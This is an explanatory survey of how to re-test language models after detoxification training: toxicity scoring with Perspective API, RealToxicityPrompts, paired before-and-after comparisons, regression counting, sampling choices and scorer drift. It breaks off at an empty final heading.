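# Testing a detoxified language model again after training

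## What detoxification changes and how toxicity is measured

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and it writes by making one prediction after another. Much of that text comes from the web, and some of it is abusive, so the model also learns insults, slurs and threats. Detoxification is any change developers make to the model, or to the procedure for generating text from it, to try to make its output less toxic. To find out whether the change worked, they test the model again with elicitation prompts, which are inputs that may or may not lead it to produce toxic text. A scorer, which can be a classifier, another language model or a panel of people, then rates the output.

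Language models produced toxic text before chatbots existed. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) estimated that 4.3% of the documents in the training corpus of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, were toxic. They also had five models write without a prompt. The most toxic of 100 passages from each model had an expected score above 0.5 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1.

### What counts as toxic

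That scale belongs to Perspective API, a free online service from Google subsidiary Jigsaw that scores short texts. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". The service also scores narrower attributes such as insult, threat and identity attack, but work on detoxification mostly reports the general toxicity score. Jigsaw says it chose the word "toxicity" over "abuse" or "hate speech" for practical and scientific reasons. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study the service, 61 of which evaluate language models with it. Most published toxicity figures use its definition, but Jigsaw will close the service at the end of 2026.

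Hartmann and colleagues dispute the definition's assumption that toxic comments drive people away. In one experiment they cite, people whose social media feeds no longer showed toxic posts spent less time there. Perspective's published definition also requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make someone leave, while the instructions for labelling its training data accepted either.

Readers disagree about what is toxic. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* surveyed 17,280 people and found that groups with a history of being harassed, such as LGBTQ+ people and young adults, were more likely to flag a random comment as toxic. A service that scores each text in isolation cannot account for who wrote it, to whom, or in what tone. Hartmann and colleagues also list studies in which the service over-flagged African-American English and harmless sentences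 that name an identity. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, still adopt the definition to keep their results comparable with earlier ones, but they warn that it covers only one kind of harm. A model that produces no insults may still repeat stereotypes that show up only across many outputs.

A higher toxicity score means that the classifier is more certain a text is toxic, not that the text is more abusive, as Welbl and colleagues explain. Gehman and colleagues treat the score as a probability because Jigsaw calibrated it, while Hartmann and colleagues call it uncalibrated because Jigsaw did so on a set in which half the texts were toxic. Both descriptions can be right, because the probability that a given score implies depends on how common toxic texts are. Where half of all texts are toxic, a score of 0.7 means a 70% probability that the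 text is toxic. Where only 2% are toxic, Bayes' rule turns the same evidence into a probability of about 5%.

Perspective was also trained on reader comments, not language model output. Gehman and colleagues judged 100 web documents by hand and agreed with Perspective on 88% of them. On 100 passages written by GPT-2, they agreed on 80%. That seems good enough for comparing averages over many outputs, but rather weak for judging any single one.

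### Ways to detoxify a model

Developers can change the model's training data. Welbl and colleagues trained a model from scratch on a web corpus after removing documents above a chosen toxicity score; their strictest threshold left 22% of the documents. Training a finished model further on non-toxic text, as Gehman and colleagues did with GPT-2, takes less compute. In *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models* (2022), Wang, Ping and colleagues had the model write the extra training text itself, kept the less toxic half, and trained on that. A recent variant, *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), rewrites toxic passages to remove the abuse while preserving the meaning.

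Preference tuning works on the model's own answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training pushes the language model towards outputs that the second model rates highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the second model and uses pairs of continuations for the same prompt, one toxic and one not. It raises the probability of the non-toxic continuation relative to the toxic one, with a frozen copy of the original model as the reference. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) built 24,576 such pairs for a mid-sized GPT-2. Training on these pairs lowered the model's toxicity score on a set of hard prompts from 0.453 to 0.208.

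Steering at decoding time changes how the next token is chosen without changing the model's weights (the numbers learned in training). The crudest version gives every word on a blocklist a probability of zero, which doesn't prevent a cruel sentence made of ordinary words. Reward-augmented decoding, which *IF-GUIDE* (2025) uses as a baseline, has a small model rate the most likely next tokens at each step and shifts probability towards those that lead to non-toxic text. PPLM, an older method, uses a toxicity classifier to nudge the model's internal state before each token. It took Gehman and colleagues 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2. Welbl and colleagues also tried filtering whole outputs. Their system drew up to four continuations and returned the first that a classifier rated as safe, or the least toxic of the four if none was. All these safeguards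 run in the software around the model, so a test of the weights alone would not include them, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without them.

Other methods edit the weights or the activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes as it processes text. Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier to find a direction in the activations associated with toxic text, then subtracted a multiple of that direction in the last layer. Toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.245 with no further training. *Self-Detoxifying Language Models via Toxification Reversal* (Leong, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) computes a new direction for each token. It runs the prompt once with a prefix that encourages abuse and once with a polite prefix, takes the difference between the activations, and shifts them away from the toxic direction. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*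 (2026) adjusts only the vectors that represent the input.

Some interventions reduce toxicity only slightly. Tian, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Detoxification of Large Language Models through Output-layer Fusion with a Calibration Model*, blended the last layer of four Llama-2 models with that of a small model that had learned from safety-training data. The toxicity score fell from 41.59 to 41.07 out of 100 on one of the four and from 41.87 to 38.59 on another. Whether a half-point change is meaningful depends on the prompts and on how many outputs were averaged.

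### RealToxicityPrompts

Most of these results come from one collection of prompts, which Gehman and colleagues released with their 2020 paper. They took sentences from OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training corpus built from pages that Reddit users had linked to. They drew 25,000 sentences from each of four equal-width toxicity bands, so half the sentences scored above 0.5, although only about 2% of the documents in the corpus do. They split each sentence in two, used the first half as the prompt, and scored the halves separately.

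The abuse in a sentence is usually in only one half, so only 21,744 of the prompts are toxic (0.5 or more), while 77,272 are non-toxic. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication study, reports that the released file has 99,442 entries. The few hundred others apparently lack a score. Leong and colleagues had to drop 93 of the 10,000 prompts they sampled because those prompts lacked one.

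Toxic prompts test whether the model continues abuse already in the prompt, while non-toxic prompts test whether it introduces abuse unprovoked. Because Gehman and colleagues deliberately over-sampled toxic sentences, an average over the whole collection does not estimate how often a model turns abusive in ordinary use. It is useful for comparing models with one another, or a model with an earlier version of it.

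For each prompt, the standard procedure draws 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. The model picks each token at random from the most likely candidates, so the same prompt can yield 24 harmless continuations and one vicious one. The full collection of prompts yields about 2.5 million continuations, and many teams use a sample instead. Welbl and colleagues found that the 20-token limit can leave too little context for a judgement and sometimes cuts a harmless word so that the remaining letters spell a rude one.

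A popular shortcut is to test only on the "challenging" subset. Gehman and colleagues selected prompts that drew at least one continuation with a score of 0.9 from each of the five unmodified models they tested. Some of these prompts are toxic themselves. Others look innocent but end on an opening quotation mark or partway through a stock phrase. Gehman and colleagues report 1,225 such prompts, while later papers, including *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) and those by Lee and colleagues and Tian and colleagues, use 1,199. The subset reflects the failures of models from 2020 and earlier, so a newer model may fail on quite different prompts.

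### Continuing a text and answering a request

RealToxicityPrompts suits a base model, which has only learned to continue text. Given the opening "The neighbours had complained again, and this time", a base model writes the rest of the sentence. A chat model receives the same words as a message from a user, so it may finish the sentence, ask what happened, offer to draft a letter, or decline. *Raising the Bar* (2024) puts the instruction "Continue writing this sentence" before each prompt to make the task clear. A chat model can still refuse, and a polite refusal gets a low toxicity score.

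The difference matters most when training turns a base model into a chat model. Part of any fall in the toxicity score may then come from the change of format, because the chat model is no longer completing sentences from web pages. A fair comparison needs the same wording, length limit and prompt format in both tests.

Prompts can also come from real conversations. *Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2024) searched a large collection of chat logs and found 6,571 messages whose *responses* a classifier rated as toxic. The researchers then ran five open models on these messages, ranked them by how toxic the new responses were, and kept 2,546. Such a set is closer to what users type, but like the challenging subset, it consists of prompts chosen because they had already drawn toxic responses.

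### Two measures and a worked example

Suppose a test has $N$ prompts and draws $k$ outputs for each, and let $s_{ij}$ be the score of output $j$ for prompt $i$. Expected maximum toxicity takes the highest score for each prompt and averages these maxima over the prompts:

$$\text{EMT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{1\le j\le k} s_{ij}$$

Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one output passes the threshold:

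$$\text{TP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\max_{1\le j\le k} s_{ij} > 0.5\right]$$

The bracket is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) noticed that the 2020 paper counts a score of exactly 0.5 as toxic, while its code does not. They follow the code. They also report the toxic fraction, the share of all outputs that the scorer classes as toxic.

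Here are three invented prompts with four outputs each:

| Prompt | Scores of the four outputs | Highest | Above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05, 0.10, 0.58, 0.08 | 0.58 | yes |
| B | 0.04, 0.12, 0.07, 0.03 | 0.12 | no |
| C | 0.92, 0.70, 0.15, 0.55 | 0.92 | yes |

Expected maximum toxicity is (0.58 + 0.12 + 0.92) / 3 = 0.54. Toxicity probability is 2/3, about 0.67. The toxic fraction is lower, at 4/12, about 0.33, because only one of prompt A's four outputs was toxic, yet the prompt counts in full towards toxicity probability.

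Suppose training greatly lowers the scores for prompt C's outputs, to 0.52, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.11. Expected maximum toxicity drops to 0.41, but toxicity probability stays at 0.67 because one output is still just above the threshold. If training had instead lowered only prompt A's 0.58 to 0.48, toxicity probability would have halved to 0.33, while expected maximum toxicity would have barely moved, from 0.54 to 0.51. Reporting both measures makes it less likely that either one will mislead readers.

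Gehman and colleagues describe expected maximum toxicity as a measure of how toxic the worst outputs are. More exactly, it measures the probability Perspective assigns to the worst output being toxic. Expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability both depend on $k$, the number of continuations per prompt, because more continuations give more chances of a high score. With one continuation per prompt, as in the 2026 replication study, expected maximum toxicity is the average score and toxicity probability is the fraction of continuations that are toxic.

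The 2020 results for GPT-2 give an idea of the usual size of these numbers:

| Version of GPT-2 | EMT, toxic prompts | EMT, non-toxic prompts | TP, toxic prompts | TP, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Blocklist of words | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| PPLM | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.17 |

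PPLM's lead is partly an artefact of sampling. The method was so slow that Gehman and colleagues drew only 10 continuations per prompt for it, and drawing fewer continuations by itself lowers the expected maximum toxicity. The blocklist achieved little. Further training on non-toxic text reduced the share of non-toxic prompts that led to abuse at least once, from 48% to 23%.

### Three questions for a test after training

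The 23% is an average, and it does not show whether those prompts had already failed before training. A fixed list of sentence openings also cannot cover everything people will type. Researchers can therefore ask three separate questions when they test a model after training.

- **Do the old failures still occur?** A re-test answers this by running the elicitation prompts from before training on the trained model. Comparing the results prompt by prompt also exposes regressions, the cases in which the later model does worse.
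- **Do unseen prompts work?** This calls for held-out prompts, which played no part in training or in choosing the model version. Gehman and colleagues took this precaution when they kept their training documents fully separate from the prompts.
- **Can someone find new ones?** Here people or programs search afresh for inputs that make the trained model produce toxic text, and they can adapt each attempt to what the model did with the last.

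## Running the same prompts before and after training

Testing the trained model only on prompts that drew abuse from the old one makes almost any training look successful, even training that changed nothing. A sounder procedure is to run the whole prompt set, including the prompts that caused no trouble, through both models again under the same conditions and compare the results prompt by prompt. Statisticians call this a paired design, and medical researchers use it when they measure the same patients before and after a treatment.

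### Setting up the comparison

Everything except the model has to stay the same between the two runs. In order, the tester should:

1. Fix the prompts word for word, and keep those that drew nothing toxic last time.
2. Fix the text around each prompt. A chat model receives a system message (standing instructions from the developer) and a chat template (the markers that show where each speaker's turn begins), and either can change how it answers.
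3. Fix the decoding settings: the temperature, the rule for which tokens the model may pick, the number of outputs per prompt and the maximum length.
4. Choose one scorer and one threshold.
5. Run both models afresh, the old one included, on the same software and hardware.
6. Score all the outputs together, and store each one with its prompt, settings and score.

Developers often change the system message in the same release as the weights. Comparing the two releases as shipped then measures the combined effect of both changes, which may be all a user cares about. To find out how much the training contributed, the tester also needs to run the old weights with the new message and the new weights with the old message.

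Output length matters because a longer text has more room for an insult. Welbl and colleagues repeated their tests with longer continuations, cut off unfinished sentences, and saw broadly the same pattern. The automatic scores also tended to match human ratings more closely. To save computing time, they ran PPLM on 10,000 prompts and the other methods on 100,000. That is fine for comparing averages, but a prompt-by-prompt comparison could cover only the prompts that both runs shared.

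The hardware is on the list because a model can answer differently on different machines even at temperature 0, the setting at which it always picks the most likely token. Processors make small rounding errors that depend on the machine and on which other requests it is handling at the same time. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, a study of whether compressed models lose accuracy. They tested Llama-3.1 8B Instruct on about 25,000 benchmark questions, and when they ran the identical command again, 1.31% of the answers switched between correct and incorrect. With a different type of graphics processor, 2.73% switched. At similar rates, a test with 1,000 prompts would show 13 to 27 changed verdicts with no change to the model.

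### A lower average with 30 new failures

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 prompts through both models, draws one output per prompt, and has a scorer label each output as toxic or not. The old model fails on 200 prompts and the new one on 80:

| | Toxic after | Not toxic after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic before | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Not toxic before | 30 | 770 | 800 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

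The overall failure rate fell from 20% to 8%. Someone who re-tested only the 200 old failures would report 150 repairs but miss the 30 prompts that failed only after training, which make up more than a third of the new model's failures.

McNemar's test, published in 1947, checks whether the fall could be luck. It uses only the 180 prompts on which the two models differ, because the 50 that failed twice and the 770 that passed twice carry no information about which model is worse. If the models were equally toxic, each of the 180 would be as likely to have changed in one direction as in the other, like a coin toss. The test statistic is the squared difference between repairs and regressions, divided by their sum:

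$$\frac{(150-30)^2}{150+30} = 80$$

If the two models were equally toxic, this number would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so 80 practically rules out luck. Kübler and colleagues recommend an exact version of the test, which compares the share of changes that were for the worse with the binomial distribution (the distribution of heads in repeated coin tosses). Here that share is 30/180, or 17%. Their version is one-sided, so it flags a problem only if the share is significantly above half.

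A confidence interval is more informative than the bare verdict. The toxicity rate fell by 12 percentage points, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15+0.03-(0.15-0.03)^2}{1000}} \approx 0.013$$

The 95% interval is about 9.5 to 14.5 points. Treating the two runs as unrelated samples would widen it to 9 to 15. The difference is small because the results changed on so many prompts. In a typical case from Kübler and colleagues' field, where a model gets about half the questions right and 10% of its answers change between right and wrong, ignoring the pairing makes the error bar 2.2 times as wide as it should be, and testers may dismiss a real loss as noise.

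Labelling outputs as toxic or not also discards information, since a score can drop from 0.95 to 0.55 without changing the label. Kübler and colleagues recommend a permutation test for continuous scores. In its usual paired form, a computer randomly chooses whether to swap each prompt's old and new scores, repeats this thousands of times, and counts how often the difference is at least as large as in the real data.

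Neither test can establish that any particular one of the 30 regressions is real. Prompts can also regress when the result is not significant. With 40 repairs and 35 regressions, McNemar's statistic would be 0.33, which is no evidence of a change in the average pass rate, even though 35 prompts that used to pass would now fail.

### Negative flips

Machine-learning researchers met the same problem in ordinary model updates, which are usually judged by whether answers are correct. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on image classifiers, calls an input a negative flip if the old model classified it correctly and the new one gets it wrong. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) extended the idea to language models. It also adopted the software-testing practice of running every update on a fixed set of cases, possibly a collection of critical ones.

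Published flip rates use different denominators. *Positive-Congruent Training* divides by all inputs, which in the example above gives 30/1,000, or 3%. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the inputs the old model got right, which gives 30/800, or 3.75%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) adds the negative flip impact, the share of the new model's errors that are new, which here is 30/80, or 37.5%. This figure may be the most useful for a detoxified model, because it can be high even when the overall rate looks excellent.

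Flips in both directions are common. *MUSCLE* (2024) found negative flips across a range of tasks and model families, with more of them when the update brought only a small overall gain. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, had two versions of the Qwen model answer 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each. Average accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but 306 questions improved and 254 got worse by more than Cacioli's margin for noise. For half of these questions, the number of correct answers out of ten changed by nine or ten.

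Sheng and Lu's results give little support for saving effort by re-running only the prompts where the old model was right but unsure, though they did not test toxicity. They studied six updates of open models, using multiple-choice, mathematics and programming questions. The old model's low confidence explained only some of the regressions, and a smaller share on harder tasks. Measures of how far the update had shifted the model's probabilities helped on some tasks, but no measure worked best on all of them.

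Researchers disagree about how much flips matter. Cacioli wants developers to report the number of changed items next to the average. Kübler and colleagues object to judging a model by its flips, because flips also occur when nothing has changed. They tested two compressed versions of Llama-3.1 8B Instruct with nearly equal flip rates, 8.71% and 9.03%. In the first, losses and gains cancelled out. In the second, about 1,240 answers got worse and 1,040 got better, a clear loss of accuracy. For a toxicity test, both positions have merit. The balance of flips determines whether the average rises or falls, but a prompt that now draws a threat is a problem for the person who receives it, however many other prompts improved. To interpret a count of regressions, the tester needs to know how many would appear between two runs of the old model.

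*(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (2023) is closer to the subject, but it studies models that detect toxicity rather than detoxified models. After an update to a commercial language model, 10.9% of its individual verdicts had regressed. The paper concludes that treating every input as its own test would be unmanageable, and recommends tracking slices, which are groups of similar inputs such as severe insults or comments about politics.

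Re-running the same prompts also misses regressions that appear only when a prompt is changed. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes "robustness negative flips", in which the new model still handles an input correctly but no longer resists small hostile changes to it. A detoxified model could likewise still pass a toxicity prompt in its old wording but fail a slight rephrasing that it passed before training.

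### Why old failures shrink without training

Suppose each of 1,000 prompts has a 20% chance of drawing a toxic output from the old model. In one run, about 200 draw one. Those 200 differ from the other 800 only by luck, so if the same model runs on them again, about 40 draw toxic outputs. A tester who looked only at those 200 would report that 160 of them, or 80%, had been fixed, even though the model hadn't changed. Prompts chosen because they failed once tend to do better the next time, which is called the selection effect. Running the full set reveals it, because about 160 of the other 800 prompts now fail and the total stays near 200.

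Real prompts differ from one another, which makes the effect smaller. Take a set in which 100 prompts always draw abuse, 500 do so 20% of the time, and 400 never do. One run again flags about 200, made up of the 100 reliable failures and 100 unlucky ones. A second run of the same model repeats all of the former and about 20 of the latter, for an apparent repair rate of 40%. More generally, if prompt $i$ fails with probability $p_i$, the expected share of flagged prompts that fail again on the unchanged model is about

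$$\frac{\sum_i p_i^2}{\sum_i p_i}$$

This equals 1 only if every prompt fails either always or never.

In the earlier example, 50 of the 200 old failures remained after training, an apparent repair rate of 75%. If the prompts were a mixture like this one, the old model would have repeated only about 120 of those failures on a second run. Training then accounts for the drop from 120 to 50, a repair rate of 58%. The old model would also have produced about 80 new failures among the 800 prompts it had passed, so the 30 new failures after training are no evidence that training broke anything, although a few of them could still be real regressions.

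The main remedy is to run the old model again and use the new results as the baseline. This applies to any list of past failures, including the prompts behind Meta's reported repair rate for Llama 2 and the benchmarks OpenAI has built from earlier models' mistakes. The challenging subset of RealToxicityPrompts is less affected, because few prompts would draw a very toxic continuation from five different models by chance.

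The other remedy is to draw many outputs per prompt from both models. Suppose the tester draws 25 new outputs from each model for one of the 30 apparent regressions, and 1 is toxic before training and 9 are toxic after. A gap that wide would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. The outputs have to be new because the selection effect applies to regressions too. The tester picked those 30 prompts because each happened to give a non-toxic output before training and a toxic one after.

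Running each prompt only once can give misleading results. Cacioli compared two versions of Llama using a single answer per question at temperature 0 and using ten sampled answers per question. The single answers flagged 329 questions as changed, but the ten samples confirmed only 246 of these and marked another 179 that the single answers had missed. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) found a similar problem with refusals, which are closer to toxicity than exam questions are. With Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the verdict from many samples 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 but only 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. Larsen considers one sample enough at temperature 0 and three enough at low temperatures, and recommends more above that.

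Even with ten samples per question, noise can be mistaken for a reliable change. In Cacioli's Qwen comparison, two extra correct answers out of ten counted as a reliable change because the analysis used one noise estimate for all 2,000 questions. That estimate was low because most questions were answered correctly every time or incorrectly every time. But if both versions answer a question correctly half the time, their scores on it would differ by two or more in about half of all comparisons, and each of those differences would count as reliable. Most of the Qwen changes were far too large for this to explain, but a toxicity test that copies the method should estimate the noise for each prompt separately.

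### How many outputs, and at what temperature

How steeply toxicity probability rises with $k$, the number of outputs per prompt, depends on how rare toxic outputs are. If each output independently has a chance $p$ of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic output is $1-(1-p)^k$:

| Chance per output | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 | k = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 2.5% |
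| 1% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 22% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 40% | 72% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 89% | 99.6% |

A model with a 1% chance of toxicity per output therefore scores 3% in a laboratory that uses $k=3$ and 22% in one that uses $k=25$. The choice of $k$ also affects how large an improvement looks. If training halves the chance per output from 20% to 10%, toxicity probability falls only from 99.6% to 93% at $k=25$, but from 49% to 27% at $k=3$. For rare failures, a large $k$ is better. A cut from 1% to 0.5% per output lowers the score from 22% to 12% at $k=25$, but only from 3% to 1.5% at $k=3$, a difference that could easily go unnoticed with a small prompt set. Reporting the toxic fraction as well avoids much of this problem, because its expected value does not depend on $k$.

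Temperature can matter even more. The model gives each candidate token a raw score, and the software divides these scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. Suppose that at temperature 1 a harmless word has a 90% chance of coming next and a slur has 10%, which is odds of 9 to 1. At temperature 0.5 the odds become 81 to 1. At temperature 0.1 they are 9 to the tenth power, about 3.5 billion to 1, so the slur would almost never appear in the test. But if the slur is the more likely word, a low temperature makes it almost certain.

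*Detoxification for LLM* follows the standard procedure of generating 25 short continuations per prompt. The model samples each token from the smallest group of candidates whose probabilities add up to 90%. The paper repeats the whole experiment with five random seeds and reports how much the results vary, which few toxicity studies do.

In its main experiments, *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* draws only three outputs per prompt, at temperature 0.1. An appendix repeats part of the work with 25 outputs at temperature 1. On the 1,199 challenging prompts, the share with at least one toxic output was as follows (both decoding methods ran at the same strength setting throughout):

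| Model and method | 3 outputs, temperature 0.1 | 25 outputs, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unchanged | 63.9% | 99.1% |
| GPT-2 Large, reward-augmented decoding | 12.0% | 48.5% |
| GPT-2 Large, SASA | 62.4% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, unchanged | 29.5% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, reward-augmented decoding | 8.8% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, SASA | 28.7% | 60.0% |

The unchanged Qwen model looks more than twice as toxic under the second set of conditions. How much each method helps also changes. SASA, which also works by shifting token probabilities, did almost nothing for GPT-2 Large at temperature 0.1 but prevented over 40% of the failures at temperature 1. According to the paper, the probabilities at low temperature are so concentrated on one token that SASA's adjustments barely move them. Reward-augmented decoding did the opposite on Qwen3-4B, helping a lot under the first conditions and hardly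 at all under the second. Because the number of outputs and the temperature changed together, these figures don't separate their effects.

The paper justifies its low temperature as normal for chat products and safety-sensitive uses. That is a fair reason if the product runs at such a setting, but a weaker reason for drawing only three outputs. A popular product may receive the same kind of request thousands of times, and users will then see replies that three draws would usually miss. It is sensible to re-test at the temperature at which people will use the model, with the same $k$ before and after training.

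### When no output is toxic

After successful training, many prompts draw no toxic output at all. That does not put the failure rate at zero. If the true chance of a toxic output is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

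The approximation works for large $n$ because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. If 1,000 trials are all clean, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. For a single prompt, the limit is 11% after 25 clean outputs and 63% after three, so three outputs are too few to show that a prompt rarely fails. A tester needs about 300 outputs to have a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in 100 outputs.

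The formula assumes independent trials, but outputs from the same prompt are not independent. If one continuation of a prompt is abusive, the others probably are too. The earlier mixture had 100 prompts that always fail, 500 that fail 20% of the time and 400 that never fail. If these are a random sample from a much larger pool of similar prompts, one output per prompt gives an estimate of the pool's failure rate with a standard error of 1.26 percentage points. Drawing 25 outputs per prompt reduces the standard error only to 0.91 points, while doubling the number of prompts, with one output each, reduces it to 0.89. The 25,000 outputs from the original prompts therefore give about as precise an estimate as 1,900 independent outputs would. More outputs per prompt help to establish whether a particular prompt fails, but estimating the failure rate for prompts in general requires more prompts.

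So 25,000 clean outputs from 1,000 prompts do not justify a limit of 3/25,000. Counting prompts instead gives a more cautious limit, which is that at most about 0.3% of prompts from the same source would produce a toxic output within 25 draws. Even this assumes that the tester picked the prompts at random from a larger population and that they are not variations on a few templates. If someone assembled the list by hand, the limit has no clear meaning beyond that list.

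A tester with a limited budget has to decide which of the clean prompts, those with no failures so far, to sample more. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) investigates whether a prompt's wording and its similarity to other prompts can help rank them by how likely they are to fail under deeper sampling.

Dropping the seemingly stable prompts is riskier. To shorten testing, Kübler and colleagues suggest removing questions whose marks never change over ten runs of the original model. On one benchmark, this removed 5,604 of 12,032 questions. When they tested a heavily compressed model, 356 of its 2,472 flips were on the removed questions. Losing 14% of the flips may be acceptable when comparing average accuracy, but in a toxicity test the missed flips could be prompts that looked safe in ten runs of the old model and fail only on the new one.

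### Chance regressions in many categories

An average can also hide a category that got worse. In Cacioli's comparison, the newer Qwen and Llama models both did better overall, but Qwen did worse in law and Llama did worse in physics. A toxicity test should report threats, sexual insults and attacks on particular groups separately, much as *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* recommends for slices of the data.

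But each extra category adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose training changed nothing and a tester checks 20 separate categories, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance that at least one appears to have regressed is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Results for small categories also fluctuate a lot. A category with 50 prompts and a steady failure rate of 20% may well show 14% in one run and 26% in the next.

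The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of categories, so each of the 20 is tested at 0.25% instead of 5%. This keeps false alarms rare but misses more real regressions. Kübler and colleagues offer an alternative called the max drop test. It takes the category with the strongest sign of deterioration and uses simulated coin tosses to estimate how often the worst of the 20 categories would look that bad by chance. Pooling all the prompts into one McNemar test works better when a change affects every category a little, while the max drop test is better at finding damage confined to one.

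The pooled test and the max drop test can disagree. For one lightly compressed version of Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, equally good models would show a pooled drop at least as large as the one observed 21% of the time. In the max drop test, which looks at the worst-affected benchmark, the figure was 1.4%. Kübler and colleagues' rule raises an alarm if any of their three tests falls below 5%, so this model counts as degraded, but the rule also allows false alarms in up to 15% of cases. A tester who gets such a mixed result can draw fresh outputs from both models for the suspect category alone. A regression that arose by chance will usually shrink or disappear in the second sample.

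## Whether the scorer measured the same thing both times

A before-and-after comparison works only if the scorer applies the same standard to both models, and scorers change too. Suppose a developer tested the old model last year, kept the result, and now tests the new model with the current version of the same scorer. In this invented example, each figure is the share of outputs that the scorer labels as toxic:

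| | Last year's scorer | This year's scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 12% | 7% |
| New model | 15% | 9% |

Both versions of the scorer rate the new model as more toxic than the old one, but the developer has only last year's 12% and this year's 9%, and so reports an improvement. This year's version flags less text, which hides the regression. An update that flagged more text would make an unchanged model look worse.

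### How Perspective's scores drifted

Pozzobon and colleagues showed how much Perspective's scores can change over time. In February 2023, they rescored the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, which Perspective had first scored before September 2020. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They call this a 49% reduction, although the two counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. The highest toxicity band shrank from 25,000 full sentences to 5,228.

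Some of these changes look like corrections. Between the older and newer versions of Perspective, the score for a sentence opening about developing an "IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02, and the score for one that describes arthropods as invertebrates fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Three prompts built around compound swear words rose from between 0.10 and 0.21 to 0.78 or more. The newer version may well be the better classifier, but an improvement disrupts a comparison over time just as much as a decline would. The distribution of threat scores also moved about twice as far as that of general toxicity, so a category-by-category report could show a large change in threats that came entirely from the scorer.

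The drift also affected the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), a public benchmark that keeps adding models. For its toxicity test, HELM drew five continuations for each of 1,000 prompts and kept the scores from when each model joined. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs of all 37 models in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old. The toxic fraction changed for 13 models, in some cases only slightly, which caused 24 changes in rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place, where first is least toxic, as its toxic fraction fell from 0.107 to 0.090. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, dropped three places even though its toxic fraction stayed at 0.101.

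Changes in the scorer also distorted comparisons between detoxification methods. The expected maximum toxicity of UDDIA, a decoding-time method, fell from 33.2% to 23.6% when the same stored texts were rescored only months after a conference accepted the paper. That paper took its baseline results from an earlier study, so it compared scores produced at different times. After Pozzobon and colleagues rescored everything, UDDIA looked worse relative to the other methods, and further training on non-toxic text looked better.

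Old labels on the prompts cause a subtler error. Many researchers score their new continuations but keep the 2020 labels that divide the prompts into toxic and non-toxic. Pozzobon and colleagues consider this incorrect. When they rescored the prompts too, the models' measured toxicity went back up, especially on toxic prompts, probably because the prompts still labelled toxic were the more abusive ones. A tester can avoid this problem by using one version of the scorer for both prompts and continuations, and keeping the same prompts in each group for both models.

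Even a single version of Perspective can give different numbers depending on how testers use it. It returns a score for the whole text and separate scores for sections of it. RealToxicityPrompts uses the whole-text score, while HELM used the score of the first section. HELM also counted identical toxic continuations of a prompt only once. For these and other reasons, its toxicity figures are not comparable with those of studies that follow the standard procedure.

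### The closure of Perspective API

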